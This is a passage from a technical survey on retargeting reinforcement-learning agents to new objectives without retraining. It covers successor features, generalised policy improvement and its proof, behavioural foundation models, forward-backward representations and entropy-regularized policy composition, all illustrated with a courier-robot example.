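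Without the third rating, every possible yard weight fits equally well. A small penalty on large weights, the usual way to break such ties, sets the yard weight to zero. The robot then turns left, which scores 7.6 against 6.2, because it had no rated example of entering the yard. To use regression, the overseer therefore has to provide examples of what the agent should avoid as well as what it should do.

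Fitting the weights can also require many labelled examples. A behavioural foundation model is a single network, pretrained without task rewards, that returns a policy for any reward supplied later. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually fit the weights for such a model to about 50,000 labelled samples from the training data. In a simulator, labelling takes almost no effort because a program computes the labels. Outside a simulator, a person may have to judge each sample, which is slow if the only evidence is a camera image. The owner of the training data also might not share it.

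Another approach is to let the agent collect the ratings while it acts. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, treat this as a bandit problem, the standard model of a player who has to try several options to find out which one pays best. After every step, their agent updates its least-squares estimate ŵ and a matrix that records which features it has met so far:

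$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{k=1}^{t}\phi_k\phi_k^\top$$

The constant λ is small and keeps the matrix invertible. The agent then picks the weights to try next:

$$w_t=\arg\max_w\ \psi(s_t;w)^\top\hat w_t+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sqrt{\psi(s_t;w)^\top V_t^{-1}\,\psi(s_t;w)}$$

Here ψ(s; w) denotes the successor features of the policy that the network returns for w. The first term is the return that the current estimate predicts for that policy. The second term is large if the policy leads to features the agent has rarely encountered, and β sets how much this counts. The agent takes one action, receives one rating, updates its estimate and chooses again. An agent with a few base policies could estimate w in the same way and score each policy with the same two terms.

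The test used a 9-by-9 grid with nine features and noisy ratings. For ten randomly drawn objectives, the agent could follow the best policy it had for the objective after about 100 to 150 ratings. An overseer could have rated each of the grid's 81 squares once with fewer ratings. The researchers set β by hand, keeping it at 1 for the first 50 steps and lowering it to 0 by step 150. Bagot and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and note that the method fails if the features cannot express the reward or if the pretrained policies are poor.

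The 2025 experiments by Rupf and colleagues provide stronger evidence for nearly the same rule. They used simulated walking, running and four-legged bodies, with four tasks for each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, their agent performed as well as one whose weights came from the 50,000 labelled samples. Rupf and colleagues also prove that the total shortfall over n episodes grows at most roughly as d√n, where d is the number of features, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a perfectly learned ψ and a reward within the span, apart from random noise. It applies to a version of the agent that changes its weights only between episodes, which learned more slowly in the experiments than the version that changes them at every step.

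A program supplied the ratings in those tests. A person who spent two seconds on each of 5,000 ratings would need almost three hours, though an agent that chose when to ask could need fewer ratings. The overseer must also account for old ratings when the objective changes. In one test, the desired walking speed began to drift after the agent had settled on its weights, and the agent struggled to track it because the earlier ratings still counted in full. It tracked the speed more accurately when the researchers discounted old ratings, but discounting them too much left it uncertain and sometimes stuck with poor behaviour.

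With online learning, the overseer doesn't have to prepare a data set or understand the features, but the agent misbehaves while it learns. A courier that has never entered the yard has no rating for it, so the second term of the formula favours policies that go in, and the robot may enter just to learn the rating. That is unacceptable if the fence is there to protect people, though harmless in a simulator. An overseer can reduce the problem by rating a few recorded yard entries beforehand and giving the agent those ratings to start from. Rupf and colleagues found that even a modest number of labelled samples quickly improved the agent's first episodes.

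### The theorem and its proof

Whatever the source of the weights, GPI comes with a guarantee, which Barreto and colleagues proved in their 2016 paper. Let π₁, …, πₙ be policies in the same environment, and let their action values under the new reward be known exactly. If π chooses, in every state, an action that maximises the largest of these values, then for every state s and action a

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ \ge\ \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

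From any point onwards, an agent that follows GPI does at least as well as it would by following any one of its base policies.

The proof extends the argument for ordinary policy improvement. Write Q_max(s, a) for the right-hand side, the best value that any base policy offers. Suppose the agent takes action a, arrives in state s′, makes a single GPI choice there, and then follows whichever base policy promised the most. Compare this with taking a and following some base policy πᵢ throughout. In s′, the GPI choice is the best over all actions and all base policies. One of the options it considers is the action of πᵢ followed by πᵢ, so it cannot come out lower:

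$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b)\right]\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\right]=Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

This holds for every πᵢ, so one GPI choice followed by a base policy is worth at least Q_max(s, a).

If the agent makes a second GPI choice one step later, before settling on a base policy, the inequality just shown implies that the value of what follows cannot fall, so the total cannot fall either. Repeating this argument shows that if the agent makes k GPI choices before settling on a base policy, its value is still at least Q_max(s, a). The part of the return that depends on the eventual base policy has a factor of γᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. In the limit, the agent makes GPI choices forever, which is the policy π, so the theorem's inequality holds.

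Errors in the learned values lower the guaranteed level in proportion to their size. Much the same proof works for stochastic base policies. The theorem does not establish that w expresses what the overseer wants. If regression has set the yard weight to zero, the robot is guaranteed to do well on an objective that has no penalty for the yard.

### Beating every base policy without reaching the best

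GPI improves on the base policies because the agent can replace a policy's next action with a better one, as the courier did when it combined a right turn with policy A, and can switch between policies along the way. Barreto and colleagues point out that if no base policy is among the best in every state, the resulting policy is never worse than any of them and is strictly better than each one in at least one state.

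The 2020 companion piece illustrates this switching with the commuter who knows three routes. Barreto and colleagues weight distance 1.5 times as much as either coffee or food. The best plan is then to visit café A, then café B, then the office, but none of the three routes does this. At home, the agent finds that the route through café A has the highest value and takes it. At café A, it compares the routes again, and now a different route, through café B, has the highest value. The agent thus follows the best path without ever representing it as a whole.

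A method that commits to one policy at the start could not have done this. According to Barreto and colleagues, earlier work by Mehta and colleagues on transfer between rewards chose a policy in this way. It measured each policy by a single number, its average reward over the whole task, and so had no basis for switching policies partway through.

The commuter example also shows why GPI can miss the best behaviour. If none of the known routes ran from café A to café B, the agent would never go from one to the other, however good the coffee. When GPI compares actions, it assumes that the agent will follow one of the base policies after the next action. Suppose the courier could save energy by turning north at two junctions in a row, but every base policy turns back at the second. At the first junction, the value of going north then includes the wasted trip back, so the courier never gets far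 enough to discover that a second northward turn would have saved energy.

Repeating the procedure to get past this limit requires further training in every round. The designer could train successor features for the GPI policy itself and add them to the set. Because this new policy is at least as good as all the old ones under the current objective, the next round amounts to ordinary policy improvement. The old policies still matter because one of them may outperform the new policy under a different objective.

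### The first experiments

In the four-room experiment of 2016, an agent with successor features earned more than twice as much reward as a policy-reuse method over 250 tasks. Barreto and colleagues also tested how much of that gain was due to GPI. For each task, they drew the points for each class of object at random between −1 and 1, while reaching the goal always earned 1 point. The agent learned a new ψ during each task and kept all the old ones. With GPI switched off, the agent acted only on its newest ψ. This version led the policy-reuse method at first, but the two ended up at the same level. The version with GPI stayed ahead of both. The averages come from 30 runs, so they are good evidence that the lasting advantage came from comparing many policies, and not merely from storing features separately from weights.

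In the same experiment, the researchers tested how robust the method was. They added 15 worthless objects in six further classes, which made most of the features irrelevant to the reward, and they added random noise to the features. Performance fell gradually in both cases.

An experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm came closer to pure retargeting. The arm had to bring its tip to one of 12 target positions. The agent trained on four of them, for 200,000 steps each, and the other eight were used only for testing. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, and w selected the current target. Whenever the agent practised one training target, its performance also improved on all the others, including the eight test targets, which had no policies of their own. On the training targets, its performance was soon nearly optimal.

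The result shows that four behaviours can serve many objectives, but the design made this easier because the features already included the distances to the eight test targets. An overseer who thought of a thirteenth target after training would have had no distance feature for it. The four-room agent and the arm also received a signal or a task description whenever the objective changed, so they did not have to detect the change themselves.

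The 2018 three-dimensional room was a harder test because the agent had to work from camera images. Episodes lasted a minute, and whenever the agent picked up an object, another of the same type appeared elsewhere in the room. Some of the nine test tasks had only positive points, some only negative points and some both. On some of the tasks with negative points, which it had never seen in training, the agent did considerably better than agents that learned each task from the images.

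An agent can avoid something without being trained to, because ψ totals all the features a policy brings about, including those its training did not reward. A policy trained to collect hats also has totals for balloons, so when balloons carry a negative reward, GPI can pick actions that lead to few of them. Similarly, the courier's policy A wasn't trained to avoid the yard, but its totals show that a right turn leads to no yard entries.

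Barreto and colleagues also measured how far GPI alone falls short of dedicated training. In a second version, the agent kept learning a specialised policy for each test task and included it in the GPI comparison. On tasks with only positive points, the extra policy made almost no difference, and the agent continued to alternate between its base policies. On tasks with negative points, combining the collecting behaviours gave a good first attempt at avoidance, but the agent gradually came to select the specialised policy in most comparisons, and its score rose above that of GPI alone.

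Barreto and colleagues found a similar result in a 2020 grid experiment. They trained one policy to seek coffee and one to seek food, then asked the agent to seek coffee while avoiding food. The agent did reasonably well immediately, whereas ordinary Q-learning started with a very low score but eventually overtook it. Alver and Precup also found such a pair of policies inadequate for this kind of objective. An overseer who depends on avoidance should therefore have a base policy trained for it, and treat avoidance built by combining other behaviours as a stopgap.

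### More accurate successor features

GPI always picks the action with the largest value in its table, so one overestimated entry can decide the action. Later work has therefore studied how ψ is trained. The usual rule moves each estimate of ψ towards a target that comes partly from the same network, but treats that target as fixed. These "semi-gradient" updates can oscillate or diverge with neural networks.

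In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) instead reduce the squared error in the Bellman equation for ψ by adjusting both the estimate and the target, since each change to the network shifts both. The features are fixed, so the collapse that Chua and colleagues found with this error cannot occur here.

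If the next state is partly random, estimating this error from a single observed step overstates it on average by the variance of the target. Averaging the target over N possible next states divides the excess by N. In versions of the four-room and arm tasks where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's own, averaging over five next states raised the final scores by 17 to 31 per cent.

Full-gradient training outperformed the older semi-gradient method in all five settings. After training on all tasks, the full-gradient agent scored 3.38 in a four-room world, against 0.41 for the semi-gradient agent, and 71.71 against 38.68 with a reaching arm. In three mazes it led by 24 to 39 per cent. The two agents had collected almost the same reward while training with the arm, so the semi-gradient agent had evidently learned each task and then lost accuracy on it as training moved on. Full-gradient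 training took no longer per step.

These large differences come from only three runs per setting, and the final test used the same tasks as the training. The results therefore show that the agent keeps its old abilities better, but not how much it improves on weights it wasn't trained on. Shrirao and colleagues also prove that training converges, though not necessarily to the lowest possible error. The proof covers versions that draw a task at random for each update, whereas the best-scoring version learned the tasks one after another.

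### Several agents at once

The theorem assumes one decision maker in an unchanging environment, and a fleet of robots violates both assumptions. Suppose two courier robots each have stored totals from a time when the other kept to the main road. When the overseer changes the weights, GPI may send both into the same narrow lane from opposite ends. They would then block each other, even though each applied GPI correctly to its own stored totals.

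Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, prove that this kind of failure can make a team perform worse than it would under any of its stored joint policies. This can happen even when each agent's reward depends only on its own actions, because a teammate's new behaviour changes which states the team reaches. Several earlier methods for teams let each agent apply GPI separately.

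One remedy is to switch the whole team, in each state, to the stored joint policy with the highest value. This restores the guarantee, but it cannot give different robots different objectives. To allow that, Zhao and Li train an additional network that chooses each agent's policy based on its teammates' tasks. It matched or beat both simpler rules on a grid and in a traffic-signal simulation with nearly 200 agents. The designer has to train this network in advance on the range of objectives the overseer may want, so switching all the robots together is better when the whole fleet can share one objective.

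## Pretraining one model for a whole range of objectives

A wider range of objectives requires more base policies, and more work to train, store and compare them. The alternative is a single network that takes the task weights as input and produces behaviour for any weights the overseer supplies.

### Task weights as an input

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, proposed a network of this kind. The network takes a state, an action and a vector z that identifies a policy, and it returns that policy's successor features, ψ(s, a, z). The vector z holds the weights for which the policy is optimal. For the courier robot, z = (10, −1, 0) identifies the policy that cuts through the yard, and z = (10, −1, −5) the one that keeps to the road.

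The value of an action under an objective w is then ψ(s, a, z)ᵀw. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) explains that the policy, given by z, and the objective, given by w, enter this formula separately. If z equals w, the agent evaluates each action assuming it will pursue w as well as it can afterwards.

The designer trains the network on recorded steps with the usual update for successor features, drawing new weights w at random for each update and assuming that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value under w. Training with many different weights produces a family of policies, and the network interpolates between the weights used in training. A courier trained with yard penalties of 4 and 6 points will probably be able to handle a penalty of 5.

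The agent evaluates each action once, however many behaviours the network contains, instead of comparing a stock of policies, so it meets the standard of instant extraction. If the network's predictions are exact, its policy is optimal for every reward in the span, whereas GPI guarantees only a policy at least as good as the base policies.

In return, the overseer loses the lower bound that GPI puts on the agent's performance. When a single network receives weights it wasn't trained on, it interpolates, and the agent has no other policy to fall back on if the interpolation is poor. Borsa and colleagues' design can restore the bound by evaluating ψ(s, a, z) for several well-trained values of z and taking the maximum, but then the agent has to compare policies again.

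Di Ventura and colleagues compared the two approaches in a four-room grid small enough to compute every error. The single network avoided the loss from having too few policies, but its predictions were less accurate, and the two approaches had similar total errors.

### Forward and backward networks

A universal network still needs a list of features, which the designer has to write or train separately. Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward representation (2021) learns the features and their totals together.

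It starts from a prediction of where the agent will go. The successor measure M gives the expected discounted number of future visits to each state under a policy, as Dayan's table does, but also works in continuous spaces. Multiplying the visits by the rewards and adding up gives the action value for any reward that depends on the state:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s')$$

A robot has too many states to store M as a table, so two networks approximate it:

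$$M^{\pi_z}(s'\mid s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that lies in state s′. The forward network F summarizes where an action leads if the agent then follows policy z. The backward network B summarizes each state as a destination. Putting the approximation into the formula for Q gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}(s,a)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,B(s')\,r(s')=F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$$

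The sum is the average of B(s′)r(s′) over the training data, and this average is the task vector z_r. To retarget the agent, the overseer therefore gives a reward to each state in a sample of the data, multiplies each state's B by its reward, and averages the results. The agent uses the task vector both to select a policy and to score its actions:

$$\pi_{z_r}(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$$

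Suppose the courier's site has four places (junction, yard, road and door) that appear equally often in the data. B(junction) is (1, 0, 0, 0), B(yard) is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Ignoring energy, the overseer assigns 10 points to the door, −5 to the yard and 0 to the other two. Each entry of the task vector is a quarter of that place's reward, so z = (0, −1.25, 0, 2.5). Each entry of F is the expected discounted number of visits to a place, divided by that place's share of the data.

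| Turn | F: junction | F: yard | F: road | F: door | Value, Fᵀz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | −5 + 9 = 4 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 7.6 | 3.24 | 0 + 8.1 = 8.1 |

The robot turns right. Nobody told the model before training that the yard might matter.

Training uses recorded steps without rewards and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)-\gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)^\top\bar B(s^+)\right)^2\right]-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\right]$$

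Here s⁺ is a state drawn at random from the data, and training treats the terms with bars as fixed. The squared term trains the prediction for s⁺ to match the discounted prediction one step later, as in the Bellman equation. The last term raises the prediction for the state the agent has just reached.

*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that F contains the successor features of a rescaled version of B. Averaging B(s′)r(s′) gives the same vector as using least squares to find the weights that best predict r from those features.

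An overseer can obtain a task vector without assigning rewards. To send the robot to a state, the overseer uses that state's B as the task vector. To have the robot imitate a demonstration, the overseer uses the average B of the states in the demonstration.

In theory, a forward-backward model gives an optimal policy for every reward if its vectors are long enough and its data cover every state. In practice, the vectors have a few hundred entries, so the model has to give different states similar vectors and cannot express every reward exactly. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) adds that models with short vectors and poor data tend to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about.

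### From simulated benchmarks to a physical humanoid

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) compared forward-backward models with many versions of successor features that used separately trained features. The forward-backward models consistently performed best. Among the others, only features built from Laplacian eigenfunctions, which vary slowly across the environment, worked reliably. Even sensible features, such as map coordinates, could fail, because a weighted sum of coordinates can reward the courier for going further east but not for stopping at door 12.

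Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a model, Meta Motivo, to control a body that is much harder to control, a simulated humanoid with 23 powered body parts. A humanoid that explores at random mostly falls over, so they used about 29 hours of recorded human movement to guide training. Another network learned to distinguish the model's movements from the recorded ones, and each policy received a bonus for movements that looked human. Training took 30 million steps in the simulator.

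They then tested the model on 45 rewards, 50 goal poses and 990 recorded motions it had not trained on. For comparison, they trained separate agents on single tasks. The table gives the model's score as a share of these specialists' scores, averaged over tasks.

| Test | Model with 25 million parameters | Model with 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Return on new rewards | 61% | 72% |
| Success in reaching goal poses | 48% | 67% |
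| Success in following new motions | 88% | 89% |

The comparison was demanding because the specialist for each reward and goal was the best of five training runs. For a new reward, the smaller model needed 12 seconds to label samples, compute the task vector and run an episode. A planner with access to the true simulator scored about 18 per cent more but took at least 30 minutes. Losing 28 to 39 per cent of the return may be acceptable for an animated character, but it is less acceptable for a courier if the loss comes from entering yards. An average over tasks does not show where the loss comes from.

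Fifty people also compared video clips of the smaller pretrained model and the specialists. They judged that both succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks, and found the pretrained model more human-like in 83 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for the specialists. The reward functions did not specify a style of movement, so the model took its style from the human recordings. This is usually welcome, but the task vector z is therefore not the only influence on what the agent pursues. The bonus for human-like movement shaped every policy during training, and an overseer cannot remove that influence by changing z. The model also struggled with movements on the ground, which were very different from those in its recordings, and it could not navigate or handle objects.

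*BFM-Zero* (2025) applied the approach to a physical robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. A single policy followed motions, reached goal poses and pursued rewards in the real world without retraining. To prepare the policy for real hardware, the designers varied the simulated robot's physical properties during training and added rewards that shaped its movements. The courier is easier to control than a humanoid, so this result makes it plausible that a pretrained model could run on it too.

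*TD-JEPA* (2025) learns its features differently, by training them together with a network that predicts a state's future features. It then finds the task vector by linear regression. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a forward-backward model on 16 simulated tasks scored out of 1,000. On the 12 tasks with walking or running bodies, TD-JEPA averaged 619 and the forward-backward model 570. On the four that involved steering a point through a maze, TD-JEPA averaged 357 and the forward-backward model 662. Because the better model depended on the type of task, a designer cannot choose one by its average on somebody else's benchmark.

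All these models received measurements such as joint angles. Learning from camera images is harder. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, found that the scores of a forward-backward model and of HILP fell sharply when the models received images. In a standing task, HILP's estimates of reward still rose with the true return, but its estimates of long-term value followed the return only weakly. An overseer could therefore confirm that such a model estimates high reward for the desired states and still find that the agent fails to reach them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained the image-processing network separately, by having it predict the effects of actions, and gave the agent a more flexible policy network. This method produced the best results in their comparison on 16 visual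 control tasks.

### Better policies than the task vector selects

The reward-fitting step can select the wrong policy even when the model contains a good one. Suppose the courier has a learned feature that equals 1 in the yard and 0.4 on the road beside the fence. The overseer wants to give 10 points for a delivery and −5 for the yard. If the data contain four road steps for every yard step, the least-squares weight on the feature is −3.05, a compromise between penalising the yard and sparing the road. Leaving energy aside, the left turn scores 5.95 and the right turn 5.78, so the robot crosses the yard. With a weight of −5, the left turn would score 4 and the right turn 4.3, so the robot would take the road.

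*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* shows that, for a given list of features, acting on the fitted reward is the best strategy on average over certain random rewards. For a particular reward, a vector other than the fitted one may do better.

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) froze the policy networks of four kinds of pretrained model and searched for better task vectors on 64 tasks, including the 45 humanoid rewards. Performance rose by 10 to 40 per cent within a few tens of episodes.

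They also investigated why the original vectors fell short. They found somewhat better policies in recorded data even when they searched with the reward that the model had reconstructed from its features. The pretrained policies were therefore not fully optimal even for their own vectors, presumably because one network had to learn all of them at once. Searching with the true reward gave consistently better results, so distortion in the reconstructed reward also contributed.

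Their most reliable search method, LoLA, samples several vectors close to the current one and runs the corresponding policies from the same starting state. It then moves towards the vectors whose policies received more reward than the others. After 20 episodes, it had improved performance by about 40 per cent on the humanoid and 10 per cent elsewhere, with no initial drop. However, LoLA has to return the agent to chosen states repeatedly. This is easy in a simulator, but someone would have to carry a real courier and its parcel back to the junction each time.

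A second method, ReLA, does not need these resets. It trains a small extra network to predict the value of the part of the reward that the features missed, then adjusts the task vector using the corrected values. Outside the humanoid tasks, it eventually reached similar scores, though its performance dropped at first in the maze. Fine-tuning the whole policy was much worse in the short run. On the humanoid, it wiped out the pretrained skills within a few steps, and they did not recover quickly. A search over task vectors has far fewer ways to go wrong because the vector has only hundreds of entries, while the policy network has millions of parameters.

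### Searching without trial runs

A courier that tries out vectors on the real site may drive through the yard while it searches. Asadulaev and colleagues avoid this by searching with recorded data alone. Their method estimates how much more often the policy for z would visit each recorded state than the data do:

$$\text{weight}(s)\approx(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s_0,a_0,z)\right]^\top B(s)$$

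The expectation is over starting states s₀ and the policy's first actions a₀. Multiplying each state's reward by its weight and averaging the results then gives an estimate of the policy's return without running it. The method adjusts z in 100 to 500 small steps to raise this estimate, with penalties for moving z far from its original value or relying heavily on a few states.

On the 16 control tasks, the average score rose from 592.5 to 627.2, or about 6 per cent. The paper reports a gain of 10 per cent because it averages the percentage gains of individual tasks, which gives a lot of weight to tasks with low initial scores. The researchers also chose the search settings separately for each task. When they used the same settings for all 16 tasks, the averages were close to 595, barely higher than before. An overseer with a new objective has no test scores to guide the choice of settings,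 so the gain with shared settings is the more realistic guide.

The humanoid's average return over 45 tasks rose by about 3 per cent, and a single arm-raising task accounted for four-fifths of the increase. The search lowered the return on 14 tasks, including doing the splits, where it fell from 132 to 53. An overseer who uses this method should therefore test both the original and the adjusted vector and keep the better one.

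*SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses no search and has a more modest aim. Its model covers a single fixed policy, such as the one that collected the data, and learns how each action changes the states the agent will visit later. Given a new reward, the agent adds each action's immediate reward to its predicted effect on later reward and favours the actions with the highest total.

With exact features, the new policy is never worse than the fixed one. Tang and colleagues prove that when the list of features is shortened, a small enough shift towards the favoured actions still improves the policy, provided that the predicted gain exceeds the error that the missing features could cause. This restores a guarantee like GPI's, but only relative to one policy. Because the method takes only a single step of improvement, the result may still be well below the best attainable.

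### Where search becomes retraining

Retargeting, as defined at the start, leaves the agent's networks unchanged. LoLA and the method of Asadulaev and colleagues qualify because they change only the task vector. ReLA is borderline because it trains a network during the search, but the resulting agent consists of its old policy network and a new vector. Fine-tuning the policy network counts as retraining, even if it takes only a few minutes.

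Di Ventura and colleagues similarly distinguish search, which selects among behaviours the model already contains, from fine-tuning, which can create new ones. For an overseer, the amount of computation matters less than whether the family of policies stays fixed. If it does, testers can try a sample of its policies before deployment, and restoring the old vector completely undoes a change. After fine-tuning, the earlier tests no longer apply, and undoing the change requires a saved copy of the old network.

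A search can still have some of the drawbacks of retraining. If it relies on trial runs, the overseer has to wait, and the agent acts in ways that nobody has approved. The vector it finds is also a poorer record of the objective, because its entries reflect whatever produced a high score rather than what the overseer asked for. It is therefore best to search in a simulator or on recorded data, and the overseer should keep the original reward with the new vector.

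If no vector gives acceptable behaviour, an overseer may do just as well to train a new model on better data as to fine-tune the existing one. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) pretrained models on a small, poor data set and then fine-tuned them on a much better one. After 250,000 training steps, the fine-tuned models did no better than models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning through practice in the environment brought no consistent gain either.

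## Blending behaviours through entropy-regularized composition

GPI values every action as if the agent will follow a single base policy afterwards. This works well when each stage of the new task needs only one of the old behaviours. It works less well when a robot arm has learned separately to stack blocks and to avoid an obstacle, and must now do both in one movement. To blend two behaviours, the agent needs actions that serve both, so its base policies must allow more than one good action.

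### Policies that keep their options open

An ordinary trained policy takes the best action in each state and never takes one that is almost as good. Entropy regularization changes this by paying the agent a bonus for randomness. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t+\alpha\,H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

The entropy H is 0 when the policy always takes the same action and log n when it chooses evenly among n actions. The temperature α sets how many points of reward one unit of entropy is worth. If the action values Q include future bonuses as well as future rewards, the best policy is the Boltzmann policy, and the value of a state is the soft value V:

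$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}\qquad V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Suppose the courier's action values at the junction are 7.1 for left and 5.39 for right. At a temperature of 1, it turns left 85 per cent of the time, and the soft value is 7.27, slightly above the larger action value because of the entropy bonus. At a temperature of 10 it turns left 54 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 practically always. Doubling every task weight has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature, so it makes the courier's choices less random. The best policy of an agent without the entropy bonus would stay the same.

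Another version penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) notes that the two versions differ only by a constant when the reference policy chooses all actions with equal probability. A reference policy can also incorporate knowledge, for example from an expert's demonstrations.

### Exact composition for "A or B"

The oldest of these methods combines objectives of the form "reach A or reach B". Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), considered systems that drift in a known way when left alone, with a controller that pays for changing the drift. If v(x) is the lowest expected total cost from state x, the desirability of the state is z(x) = exp(−v(x)), and it satisfies

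$$e^{q(x)}z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[z(x')\right]$$

Here q(x) is the cost of being in state x, and p describes the drift. The equation is linear and, unlike the usual Bellman equation for optimal values, contains no maximum. Because it is linear, a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution.

Now take several problems that differ only in the cost fₖ of the states where a trip can end, and give a new problem the final cost

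$$f(x)=-\log\sum_k w_k\,e^{-f_k(x)}$$

This cost is low wherever any of the old final costs is low, so it acts as an "or". At the end states, the new desirability equals Σ wₖzₖ by definition. Because the equation is linear, the same sum gives the desirability at every other state. The best policy for the new problem mixes the old policies at each state x, with weights proportional to wₖzₖ(x).

For example, the courier robot may leave a parcel at either of two doors. If the expected cost is 1 for door A and 3 for door B, and the weights are equal, the policy for door A makes up 88 per cent of the mixture. This share changes as the robot moves. Todorov combined controllers for two targets of a simulated arm. The combined controller chose a target according to the starting position and could switch targets if something knocked the hand off course.

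van Niekerk and colleagues proved a matching result for entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, with

$$Q=\alpha\log\sum_k w_k\,e^{Q_k/\alpha}$$

As the temperature approaches zero, this becomes the largest of the old action values. The rule then looks like GPI, but it gives an optimal policy rather than just an improved one. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended exact composition to all Boolean operators, including "and" and "not".

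All these results require that the tasks share their dynamics and running costs, and that their rewards differ only where a trip ends. Van Niekerk and colleagues also assume that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) note in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* that Todorov's class of problems further requires noise and control to act in the same directions. An overseer could use exact composition to change which doors the courier may deliver to, but not to add a penalty for crossing the yard, because the crossing happens in the middle of a trip.

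The conditions are difficult to relax. As *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) explains, the value of an end state is its reward, so any formula that combines values exactly must be the same as the formula that combines the rewards. Most such formulas give wrong values in the states before the end.

### Additive composition for "A and B"

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that "and" is much more useful than "or" for robots, because it lets a designer split a task into requirements that must all hold. Instead of training a policy for every combination of requirements, they train one entropy-regularized policy per requirement and average the action values. For two objectives with weights b and 1 − b, the blend acts on

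$$Q_\Sigma(s,a)=b\,Q_1(s,a)+(1-b)\,Q_2(s,a)$$

The resulting Boltzmann policy is proportional to π₁ᵇπ₂¹⁻ᵇ, so an action needs a reasonable probability under both policies to be likely in the blend. Suppose one policy chooses among three actions with probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and the other with (0.10, 0.45, 0.45). An equal blend takes the middle action 51 per cent of the time and each of the others 24 per cent. Two deterministic policies might have chosen the first and third actions, which would not have indicated that the middle one suited both.

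The blend is meant to maximize the weighted average of the two rewards, which only approximates requiring both objectives. With equal weights, an agent that fully achieves one objective and ignores the other still earns half the reward. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1, so an overseer cannot use this method to reverse an objective the agent has learned.

### Why the average is too high

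Q₁ is the value of an action if the agent then does its best for the first objective, and Q₂ is its value if the agent then does its best for the second. Their average is therefore correct only if the agent can do its best for both objectives at once.

Suppose the courier has one parcel, and the left turn now leads to a hall with two doors, A and B. The right turn leads to a reception desk. The first objective gives 2.2 points for a delivery at door A, the second gives 2.2 for one at door B, and both give 2 for one at the desk. The temperature is 1, γ is 0.9, and energy doesn't count. In the hall, the first policy chooses doors A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the second with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging the two policies' action values at the junction gives 2.07 for left and 1.80 for right. But under an equal blend of the objectives, a delivery at either door gives only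 1.1 points, compared with 2 at the desk.

The size of the error follows from the Boltzmann formula, which can be rearranged as Qᵢ = Vᵢ + α log πᵢ. Substituting this into the soft value of the averaged action values gives

$$\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q_\Sigma(s,a)/\alpha}=b\,V_1(s)+(1-b)\,V_2(s)+\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_1(a\mid s)^b\,\pi_2(a\mid s)^{1-b}$$

The average of the action values one step earlier includes only the first two terms on the right. The last term is never positive, because the sum inside the logarithm cannot exceed 1. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, trace this bound to Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products.

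In the hall, with b = ½, the sum is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, so the error, −log 0.6, is about 0.51. If the two policies agreed, the sum would be 1 and the error 0. If they chose with probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), the error would be 1.61, and for two deterministic policies that choose different doors it would be infinite. Discounting the 0.51 by one step gives 0.46, so the true value of turning left is 2.07 − 0.46 = 1.61, which is less than the 1.80 for turning right.

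Disagreements in later states add to the error. Repeating the calculation from those states can only lower the estimate, which converges to the optimal value, so additive composition never underestimates that value.

### How far the blend can fall short

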